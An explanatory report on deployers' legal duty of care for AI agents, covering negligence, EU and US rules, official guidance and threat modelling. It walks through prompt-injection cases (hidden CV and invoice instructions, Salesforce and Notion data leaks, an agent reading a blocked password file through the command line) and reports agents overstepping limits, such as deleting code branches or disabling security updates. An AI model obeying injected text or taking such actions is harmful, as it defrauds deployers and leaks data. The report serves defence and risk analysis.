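# Reasonable Care When Companies Deploy AI Agents: Mapping Prompt Injection, Limiting Access and Requiring Human Approval

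## What AI agents do inside a company, and what reasonable care means

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as email, code or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process paperwork. This work requires the kind of access that companies used to give only to staff and contractors. The company that puts an agent to work is the deployer, and the company that builds the model, or the agent product around it, is the developer. If an agent pays the wrong account or deletes the wrong records, a court may have to decide whether the deployer took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible company would take in the same circumstances, given what it could have known at the time.

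A careful company identifies where hostile text can enter, limits what the agent can access, requires a person to approve actions that could cause serious harm or are hard to undo, and keeps records. If an agent reads strangers' messages and can also move money or data, a company that skipped these steps would probably struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care, because the danger is publicly known and most of the precautions are long-standing. Few courts have ruled on harm done by AI, so this is a prediction based on existing law.

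### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a "token") at a time. On its own, the model produces only text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes "scaffolding software" in its definition of an agent. This code gives the model tools so that it can act. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to search a mailbox or update a record, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another step, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or something stops it.

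The deployer's instructions set the task. Credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) let the tools log in to company systems and determine what the agent can do there, whatever the instructions say. Many agents also have a memory that carries notes between steps or days, so a document read in March can affect what the agent does in April. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, says that some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. A deployer therefore cannot learn everything an agent will do by watching it do the job correctly once.

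ZwillGen's *Understanding AI Agents* (2025), a law firm's guide, compares an agent to a contractor to whom the client hands certain keys and whose use of them the client watches. The comparison works well for access but less well for judgement, because an agent may carry out a high-stakes step just as it would a routine one, where a decent contractor would stop and call the client. Unlike a contractor, an agent also cannot be sued.

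### An invented example: the invoice agent

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a wholesaler's AI agent reads 4,000 supplier invoices a month from an email inbox, matches them to orders and schedules the payments. The agent also changes bank details in the supplier database about 40 times a month, because suppliers switch banks. Anyone who has the inbox's address can send email to it.

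The arrangement resembles a scenario that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first turns the agent on. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work. At the wholesaler, the same theft would take one change of bank details and one payment, both of which the agent handles every month. The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers does not seem to be one.

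### Why an email can redirect an agent

Older software has a version of this problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field on a web page, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark part of a request as data so that the database will never execute it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this solution doesn't work for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives both as one sequence of text and predicts the next token, without any built-in marking of which words are instructions and which are data. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* also attributes the weakness of agents to their design, which generally requires combining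 the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input.

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content such as an email, a file or a web page, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

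At the wholesaler, an attacker might hide a line in white type on an invoice, telling the agent to replace a supplier's account number. The instruction can also be in visible text or a file's metadata, according to an article on the legal technology site LLRX. An ordinary fraudster might write "we have changed banks", a lie that deceives human clerks too. With an injection, the attacker can go further and tell the agent to skip the usual check, or to edit the record of another supplier who has sent nothing.

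Developers train models to rank the deployer's instructions above anything they find in a document, and vendors sell filters that look for hostile text. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder but thinks the risk may never go away entirely. LLRX uses a calculation to show that even a very good filter can let attacks through. If defences stop 9,999 attempts in every 10,000, and an agent meets 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. If defences stop 99 in 100, the chance is about the same after only a hundred attempts. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, so it may understate the risk if an attacker can see what failed and try again. But only hostile invoices count as attempts, and nearly all of the wholesaler's 4,000 monthly invoices are honest. The wholesaler cannot know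 in advance how many will be hostile.

David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone who lacks its powers can manipulate it into using them on their behalf. The deployer should plan as though an attacker could use the agent's tools directly. For the wholesaler, that means asking what a stranger would do if they could edit the supplier file and schedule payments.

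### Harm with no attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is trying to misdirect them. NIST treats this as a separate risk, in which a model that no one has tampered with still behaves in a way that threatens a company's systems or data. One form of this risk is specification gaming, where the agent meets the literal goal in a way its deployer didn't want. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts.

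Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log of misbehaviour by the company's coding agent. The agent deleted branches of code on a remote server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was pursuing the user's task but went beyond what the user would have approved. In another case, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although that job could have been someone else's. Similarly, an invoice agent told to clear a backlog may pay the wrong firm if two suppliers have nearly identical names and an invoice matches no order exactly.

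The developer chose these examples from its own staff's use, so they show that such things happen, but not how often. They also show why a filter for hostile text is not enough, since none of them involved hostile text. An attacker will aim for the most valuable action within reach and can keep trying, while an overeager agent may do harm somewhere nobody thought to guard. Limiting the actions an agent can take helps against both. Anthropic also concludes that the defence is to block the dangerous action, whatever led the agent to it.

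### Least privilege and approval gates

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. ZwillGen suggests a database login that can read but not write. The wholesaler's agent has to see orders to match invoices against them, but it doesn't need to change them. It could also submit a change of bank details as a request without being able to save it. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could not edit the supplier file, because the stranger cannot edit it.

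An approval gate is a point, enforced outside the model, at which an action waits until an authorised person approves it. Gates belong in front of actions that are hard to undo or harmful if wrong, such as paying money, deleting records or sending data outside the company. Enforcement outside the model matters because other text the model reads may override an instruction to ask before changing bank details. If the supplier database refuses to save a change without a manager's login, an email cannot bypass that check by instructing the agent, although it may still fool the manager. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent.

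Products are moving away from asking a person to approve each action. On most of its plans, Anthropic has begun replacing that approval with an automated check (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Such a check may well stop more dangerous commands than a tired user does, but it is not an approval gate in the sense used here, because no person approves the action.

Both controls come from ordinary computer security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's notice that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. A deployer would therefore find it hard to claim that nobody knew what to do, but would have some room to argue about how much adapting a sensible company would have done by a given date.

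### The four parts of negligence

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom it was owed. It belongs to tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what a claimant in the United States must ordinarily prove:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant care, as a driver does to pedestrians.
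- Breach: the defendant fell short of that care, for example by looking at a phone instead of the road.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises.

Suppose a line in an invoice makes the wholesaler's agent email the whole supplier file to an outsider, who uses it to defraud one of the suppliers. The supplier must first show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care over those details. Breach would depend on whether a sensible wholesaler lets an agent that reads strangers' mail send files out unchecked, and a court may weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. On causation, the supplier would argue that a person asked to approve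 the email would have stopped it. Damage could be the hardest element because the supplier has lost only money. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss than for injury or damaged property, so the claim can fail even if the wholesaler was plainly careless.

If the agent pays a fraudster, the wholesaler is the first to lose money. The unpaid supplier can usually claim the price under its contract without proving negligence. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that, in English law, contract generally settles who bears a loss among the companies in an AI supply chain, and negligence is the main route for people who have no contract to rely on. Whittaker was summarising a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, and had served on the statement's expert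 panel.

The Taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI. MacKenzie, a retired American judge, agrees in *AI Tort Liability* (2025), and writes that a deployer can be careless by choosing a system unfit for the task, failing to train staff on its limits, or letting it run without adequate human oversight. MacKenzie adds that courts can divide fault among developer, deployer and user, which would matter to a wholesaler trying to recover its money from the developer. These views don't bind courts, and Whittaker observes that very few AI liability cases have reached one.

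English law may treat the two sources of harm differently. In Whittaker's summary, a deployer will probably not be liable when a wrongdoer misuses its AI, unless the danger was obvious, but probably will be liable for harm the AI does on its own, unless nobody could have foreseen that harm. A misdirected payment with no attacker falls fairly clearly under the second rule. A poisoned invoice is harder to place, because a criminal wrote it but the company's own agent acted on it. Public warnings such as David C's at least make it difficult for a deployer to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

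### Strict liability, and an employer's liability for its staff

Strict liability does not require carelessness. Its best-known form is product liability, which lets someone injured by a defective product recover from the commercial seller without proving negligence. The wholesaler does not sell agents, so such a claim would be against the software supplier. In England it would probably fail at present. Whittaker explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into physical goods but is unlikely to cover pure software, a gap the Law Commission intends to review.

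An employer can also be liable without any fault of its own when an employee commits a wrong in the course of the job. The Taskforce rejects treating an AI agent as an employee for this purpose in English law, because an AI system is not a legal person and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The wholesaler would still be liable for a clerk who carelessly approved a false change of bank details. Some duties also stay with whoever owes them, no matter who does the work. A hospital trust, for example, cannot defend an injured patient's claim by blaming the developer of a faulty tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Taskforce expanded its discussion of these duties in its final text.

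Outside those special duties, an English claimant suing the wholesaler in negligence cannot win just by showing that the agent made a mistake. The claimant has to point to something that people at the company did or failed to do, such as giving the agent write access to the supplier file or letting a change of bank details take effect without anyone checking it.

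## What laws and official guidance already ask of companies that deploy agents

If the wholesaler's agent leaks the supplier file or pays a fraudster, a claimant's lawyer will look for a specific rule that the wholesaler broke. In late 2026, few rules cover these cases. Most AI statutes either protect individuals from unfair decisions about jobs, loans or housing, or target the companies that make AI products. None of the AI statutes below requires an ordinary business to limit an invoice agent's access or to have a person approve its payments. Official guidance recommends both in some detail and is voluntary, but a court may treat it as evidence of what a sensible company would have done.

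### California: no defence that the AI acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) plainly covers companies that deploy AI. It adds one section to the state's Civil Code, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The start date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The bill defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, and an invoice agent fits that definition.

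The section creates no new claim, so someone suing the wholesaler in California would still have to prove negligence or some other existing wrong. It also preserves other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. If a hidden line in an invoice made the agent leak the supplier file, the wholesaler could not use the defence that the agent did it by itself, but it could argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that the developer should bear part of the loss.

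My guess would be that this changes few outcomes in negligence.

A court was already unlikely to accept a company's excuse that its software had acted unexpectedly. In practice, this keeps the argument focused on what the company knew and what it did about it.

### Colorado: a duty of reasonable care that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, included a duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system's output. The legislature replaced the act in May 2026 with SB 26-189. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the new law drops that duty and no longer requires deployers to run risk management programmes or carry out annual impact assessments.

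The repealed duty concerned discrimination, not security or misdirected payments, and the repeal did not change ordinary negligence law. A Colorado company that lets a stranger's email redirect its agent therefore faces the same negligence claim as before.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the new law, describes narrower duties that start on 1 January 2027. They apply when a system processes personal data and materially influences a decision about an individual's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The deployer must tell people it is using the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.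 Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, because the law gives individuals no new right to sue.

In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a lawsuit by x.AI might delay the start date, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, still gave it as 1 January. California's rules on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, start the same day. Colorado's detailed rules were unfinished in October. That month, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was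 not binding.

Colorado's law does not cover the wholesaler's agent because matching invoices and paying suppliers are not among the kinds of decisions the law lists. If the wholesaler used a similar agent to sort job applications, the law would probably apply.

### The EU AI Act and its high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

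Article 14 requires the provider, roughly what this report calls the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

Article 26 covers the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its main demands:

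- Follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- Monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them.

These duties overlap with good practice for agents, but they leave out much of what would protect the wholesaler. Article 26 does not require a deployer to restrict an agent's credentials or to keep strangers' text away from its payment tools. The Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems fall mainly on the provider.

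The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Agent products change often, so the value of that exemption will depend on which updates count as significant.

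### Why many business agents fall outside the high-risk rules

The Act regulates AI systems by their purpose and has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that it does not define "agent" either, and they sort common business agents by the laws that apply to each. One of their categories covers agents almost identical to the wholesaler's: they extract data from invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment. The paper treats such an agent as high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. A recruitment agent is already high-risk if it ranks applicants.

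The Act's categories don't depend on how much money or access an agent has. The high-risk rules cover an agent that can only rank CVs, though they may not cover one that can empty a company's bank account. That makes sense for a law concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, but a company can't assume that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised just because it isn't classed as high-risk.

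It is less settled whether general-purpose agents are high-risk. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification for consultation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. But another firm, Hogan Lovells, points out that under the draft a system counts as high-risk if the provider's instructions and marketing don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The firm calls this a very significant expansion that could cover agents and chatbots. A wholesaler that bought a general office agent advertised as helping with "anything from hiring to invoices" might therefore be more likely to have a high-risk system than one that bought a dedicated invoice tool.

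A company can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between several agents, either. According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines assess connected agents as a whole if they share a purpose or jointly influence a decision about an individual. Only separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work can fall outside the rules.

Some duties apply whatever the risk category. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This is softer than the original duty, which was to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Act's transparency obligations also still generally apply from 2 August 2026 after the July amendments, according to the law firm Steptoe. For a European wholesaler, the literacy duty is more relevant, because the clerk who checks changes of bank details ought to know that a document can contain instructions to the agent.

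### European product liability and data protection

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so defective AI systems fall under strict liability. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

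The directive targets producers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. A company that only uses an agent is not among them, but it could become one by substantially modifying the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Ordinary configuration, such as connecting an agent to a mailbox, seems unlikely to meet that test, but rebuilding a vendor's agent and offering it to customers might.

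The directive would not help the wholesaler recover a stolen payment. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damage to property or loss of data, and it excludes property and data used for business. Someone could have a claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs, but a supplier company that lost money to a fraudster would have to rely on contract or negligence.

Data protection law fits the invoice agent better than the AI Act or the directive does. Nannini and colleagues list the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the laws that an invoice agent triggers, because invoices contain data about employees and vendors. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. This is close to a statutory duty of reasonable care, and it already binds the deployer. But it covers only personal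 data. The wholesaler would have to justify its security under Article 32 if the agent emailed out a file containing sole traders' names and bank details. The GDPR would probably be of little relevance if the agent only paid the wrong limited company.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Trump administration has preferred existing law to new AI rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event that companies should not escape liability by talking about agents as if they were people. He compared an agent to a tool, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

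In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This conclusion rests on Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story". The advice is sensible, but Zweifel-Keegan's description of it as a "de facto federal standard" seems premature. A chairman's remark at a conference is not a regulation, and the FTC would have to prove a breach of Section 5 in each case.

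Ferguson has also been reluctant to apply that section broadly. Two years earlier, in a dissent over the AI writing tool Rytr, he argued that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial injury that people could not have avoided. The FTC later cancelled its order against Rytr. The agency's 2026 investigation concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, after incidents that included OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. None of the three resembles a deployer such as a wholesaler that bought an agent to process invoices. A retailer whose agent exposed thousands of customers' details would be a more natural target than the wholesaler.

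The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, has a different gap because it requires intentional access. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that the act is poorly suited to agents. If the wholesaler's agent broke into a supplier's system while looking for a missing invoice, a prosecutor might struggle to show that any person intended it. The supplier might still have a negligence claim, which does not require proof of intent.

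### Bills before the US Congress

The main liability bills focus mainly on developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two from autumn 2026. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

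The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would apply to some deployers. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers, and a deployer could be liable in a developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A company that used an agent as its developer intended, but gave it far too much access, would not clearly have done either.

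None of these three proposals would give the wholesaler a list of precautions to take. They might mainly make it easier for a deployer to shift part of a loss to the developer. Stanciuc reports that it remains unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should be blamed when an agent goes wrong.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Official guidance is much more specific than these laws. The broadest government document is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Centre and its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance published in May 2026. The agencies divide the risks into five groups:

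- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, so an error or attack does more damage. In the agencies' procurement example, other agents had also come to trust the compromised agent's output, which gave the attacker influence beyond its own permissions.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is insecure in the way the company set it up. A customer support agent might check its permissions only at start-up, so that an attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can keep using them and move on to the agents that handle refunds.
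- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in a way its owner did not want. In one example, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.
- **Structure:** faults spread through connected agents and tools. One agent invents an answer, and the next accepts it as true.
- **Accountability:** several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered records make it hard to find out which one caused it.

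An invoice agent could face all five, even at a company with no interest in elaborate AI systems. The first two matter most for a single agent because the deployer directly controls them by issuing the credentials and deciding which tools to connect.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet the same document explains how to control high-impact actions. These are consistent if the controls are meant to stop a low-risk task from becoming a high-risk one, and the agencies do recommend mechanisms that prevent this. On that reading, the wholesaler could let the agent extract invoice numbers and match them to orders, but would leave the final payment and any change of bank details to a person.

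The agencies say operators should prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions "without prior human approval" and should add checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Operators should also quarantine requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want human approval in addition for high-stakes ones.

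The agencies address their advice on approval, and much of their advice on privileges, to vendors and operators, so a deployer can't easily dismiss it as a matter for the company that trained the model. They also tell organisations to carry out threat modelling when planning a deployment, to start with limited access, and to extend it only as evaluation supports it.

The document could also help a deployer's defence. The agencies concede that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that weaknesses in current tests can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A company could fairly cite this if a claimant argued that better testing would have exposed an obscure flaw. The concession would be a weaker answer to a claim that the company let the agent change bank details without anyone checking, since the agencies' advice on that point does not depend on new tools.

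### Guidance from industry, standards bodies and Singapore

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes security as a shared responsibility. It assigns deployers the established controls: isolating the agent from other systems, limiting privileges, monitoring for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keeping audit logs. The Forum's members develop the most advanced models and have an interest in giving deployers a large share of the work, but the division is reasonable here because the wholesaler decides what its agent can log in to, and the developer usually does not.

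The Forum also repeats a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta". An agent poses a much greater risk to private data when it can access that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. For higher-risk uses, one proposed remedy is to remove at least one of the three. The wholesaler's agent has all three if it can read the supplier file, open invoices from strangers and send email. Removing outgoing email would make the file harder to steal, but it would not stop a false change of bank details, because that attack needs only untrusted content and the power to edit a record.

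OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first entry is hijacking of the agent's goals, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges. A lower entry covers people's tendency to trust an agent too much, which an attacker can exploit to get a harmful action approved. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work as a starting point for threat modelling.

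Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment, and set checkpoints at which a person must approve sensitive actions. Its examples of actions that are hard to reverse include payments. The framework also recommends that companies train the people who use agents and check whether human oversight is working.

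NIST is at an earlier stage. It requested information on agent security and summarized the responses, but neither document set controls. In 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to systems with one or more agents, and in February 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards. Still, the Forum recommends NIST's existing frameworks for the infrastructure around an agent, so a company need not wait for an agent standard before it restricts, for example, a database login.

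| Guidance | Access | Prompt injection | Human approval | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Minimum needed for the task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions | Filter and validate inputs, but use several layers of defence | Before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide which | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
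| Frontier Model Forum | Least privilege; in higher-risk uses, avoid the "lethal trifecta" | Don't rely on detection alone; put firm limits outside the model | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Weigh security against usefulness |
| OWASP | No more access or autonomy than the task needs | Goal hijacking is the first of ten threats | Before high-impact actions | A catalogue of threats, not a full management programme |
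| Singapore | Limit tools, data and autonomy in advance | Assess it as a threat and test defences | At set checkpoints, including before payments | Train users and check that oversight works |

All four include the same basic precautions. They were all public by mid-2026, so a company that switched on an invoice agent that autumn could have read them first.

The Five Eyes agencies and the Forum disagree about how much risk a company may accept to get a useful agent. The Five Eyes agencies would keep agents to low-risk work, while the Forum would let the wholesaler weigh the benefits of paying suppliers through an agent, provided that it considered the controls. The Forum is also more doubtful about human approval, because users who click through requests without reading them can create an "illusion of oversight". That risk is a reason to design approvals carefully, but the Forum still calls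 human oversight a core safeguard.

### What companies do in practice

SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, surveyed 353 IT professionals in 2025 and found that 82 per cent of their organisations used AI agents, but only 44 per cent had policies to secure them. SailPoint benefits from concern about access, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many companies adopted agents before they had rules for them. Having a policy is also weak evidence that a company's systems enforce it.

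IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 97 per cent of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, and the figure covers only the 13 per cent or so (roughly 78) that reported an incident involving their AI models or applications. The report has no comparison group of companies without an incident, so it cannot show how much the missing controls raised the risk. Both surveys cover AI use in 2025, and neither shows how many companies require a person to approve an agent's payments.

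### What insurers exclude and require

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, to be used in policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

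For a stolen payment, the wholesaler would more likely turn to its crime or cyber insurance. Policies that cover payment fraud often require the company to confirm a change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file. Some also cover only cases where a fraudster deceived an employee, and an AI agent is not an employee. If the agent changed the account number and paid the invoice with nobody involved, the insurer could dispute the claim on both grounds. The wholesaler should check the policy wording before it lets the agent change bank details or pay invoices, and should still have a person make the confirmation call.

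## Mapping where hostile instructions can enter

Before a company can decide what to restrict, it needs to know who can get text to its agent and what that text could make the agent do. A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could target, who might try, by what route, with what result, and what stops them. For an agent, most of the unfamiliar work is finding the injection surface, which is every source through which outsiders can influence the text that reaches the model. A few people should be able to complete the threat model for a single invoice agent in a few days, so the wholesaler would struggle to argue later that it was too great a burden.

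### The procedure

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, starts with four general questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For an agent, these questions become six steps.

1. List every input, meaning everything whose text ends up in front of the model, including content the agent fetches for itself.
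2. Beside each input, write down who can write to it. The answer is the least trusted person who can, even if somebody else usually does.
3. List every tool and every credential, with what each one allows.
4. Draw the paths that run from inputs outsiders can write to, through the model, to actions.
5. Rate each path by how much harm it could do and how easy it would be to use.
6. Record which control cuts the path, and who accepts the risk that remains.

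The first step goes wrong if the team works from a design document. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises modelling the system as it really operates, and singles out the software that assembles the model's input from instructions, retrieved documents and memory. At the wholesaler, someone should check exactly what the software sends to the model for a real invoice. The input may include the whole email thread, the attachment's file name and a notes field the team had forgotten.

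For the third step, the Australian Government's technical standard for its own agencies recommends listing the tools, programming interfaces and other resources each agent needs and limiting the agent to those. The credential often matters more than the tool's name, because a tool called "read invoices" may log in with an account that can also edit suppliers. An agent can also use one tool to get around the limits on another. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a test of Google's coding tool Antigravity by the security firm PromptArmor. The agent's file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file of passwords, so the agent read it through the command line.

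In the fourth step, the team should assume that any hostile text the model reads can trigger any action the agent can take. This follows from David C's advice to treat the model as a confusable deputy, and it makes the map simple to draw. If outsiders can write to six inputs and the agent can take five actions, the map has thirty paths, most of which will turn out to be of little interest.

Rating them is harder. The usual method multiplies impact by likelihood, but Microsoft objects that this lets teams dismiss severe risks as unlikely. It proposes using impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response, partly because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide product. At the wholesaler, which handles 4,000 invoices a month, a random one-in-a-million event would happen about once in 21 years. But a thief who finds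 an easy path will use it on purpose, so ease of attack is a better guide than past frequency. The wholesaler should still write down its estimate of likelihood, since a court weighing a precaution may ask how probable the harm looked at the time.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want company policy to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents, which is why the sixth step includes a name. The drawback is that a signed note accepting the risk of a poisoned invoice proves that the company foresaw it, and a claimant's lawyer may obtain the note. But with so many public warnings about prompt injection, a company gains little by keeping no record, and it loses its best evidence that it considered the problem.

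### Inputs that companies miss

Most companies will list email as an entry point, but fewer will list the calendar. Anyone who can send an invitation can write its title and description, and an agent that helps someone prepare for the day will read both. Attackers can also use a calendar to extract data. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker takes over an AI office assistant, has it search the user's files, and receives the results in a meeting invitation.

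Text from strangers also reaches company records through support tickets and web forms, which can make it look internal. In 2025, Sasi Levi and the security firm Noma Security showed that an outsider could put instructions into Salesforce's public form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the company's AI agent about that enquiry. The agent then leaked the email addresses of other sales contacts through an image request to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted but had allowed to expire. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw.

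Shared documents can carry hostile instructions too, because the person who opens a file often didn't write it. Willison describes a demonstration by Abi Raghuram in which hidden text in a PDF led Notion's agent to collect a client list and send it out inside a web search. Microsoft points out that models that accept images and audio can also take instructions from them, so a scanned invoice deserves no more trust than a typed one, and a filter that reads only typed text will miss any instructions in the scan.

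For agents that browse or write code, hostile instructions can come from much of the internet. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity began with a web page that posed as a technical guide and contained instructions in type too small to notice. Code repositories can carry hostile instructions in comments, documentation and bug reports, and anyone can file a bug report on a public project. Willison also worries about third-party packages whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Developers routinely follow setup instructions, so an agent that did the same would look normal.

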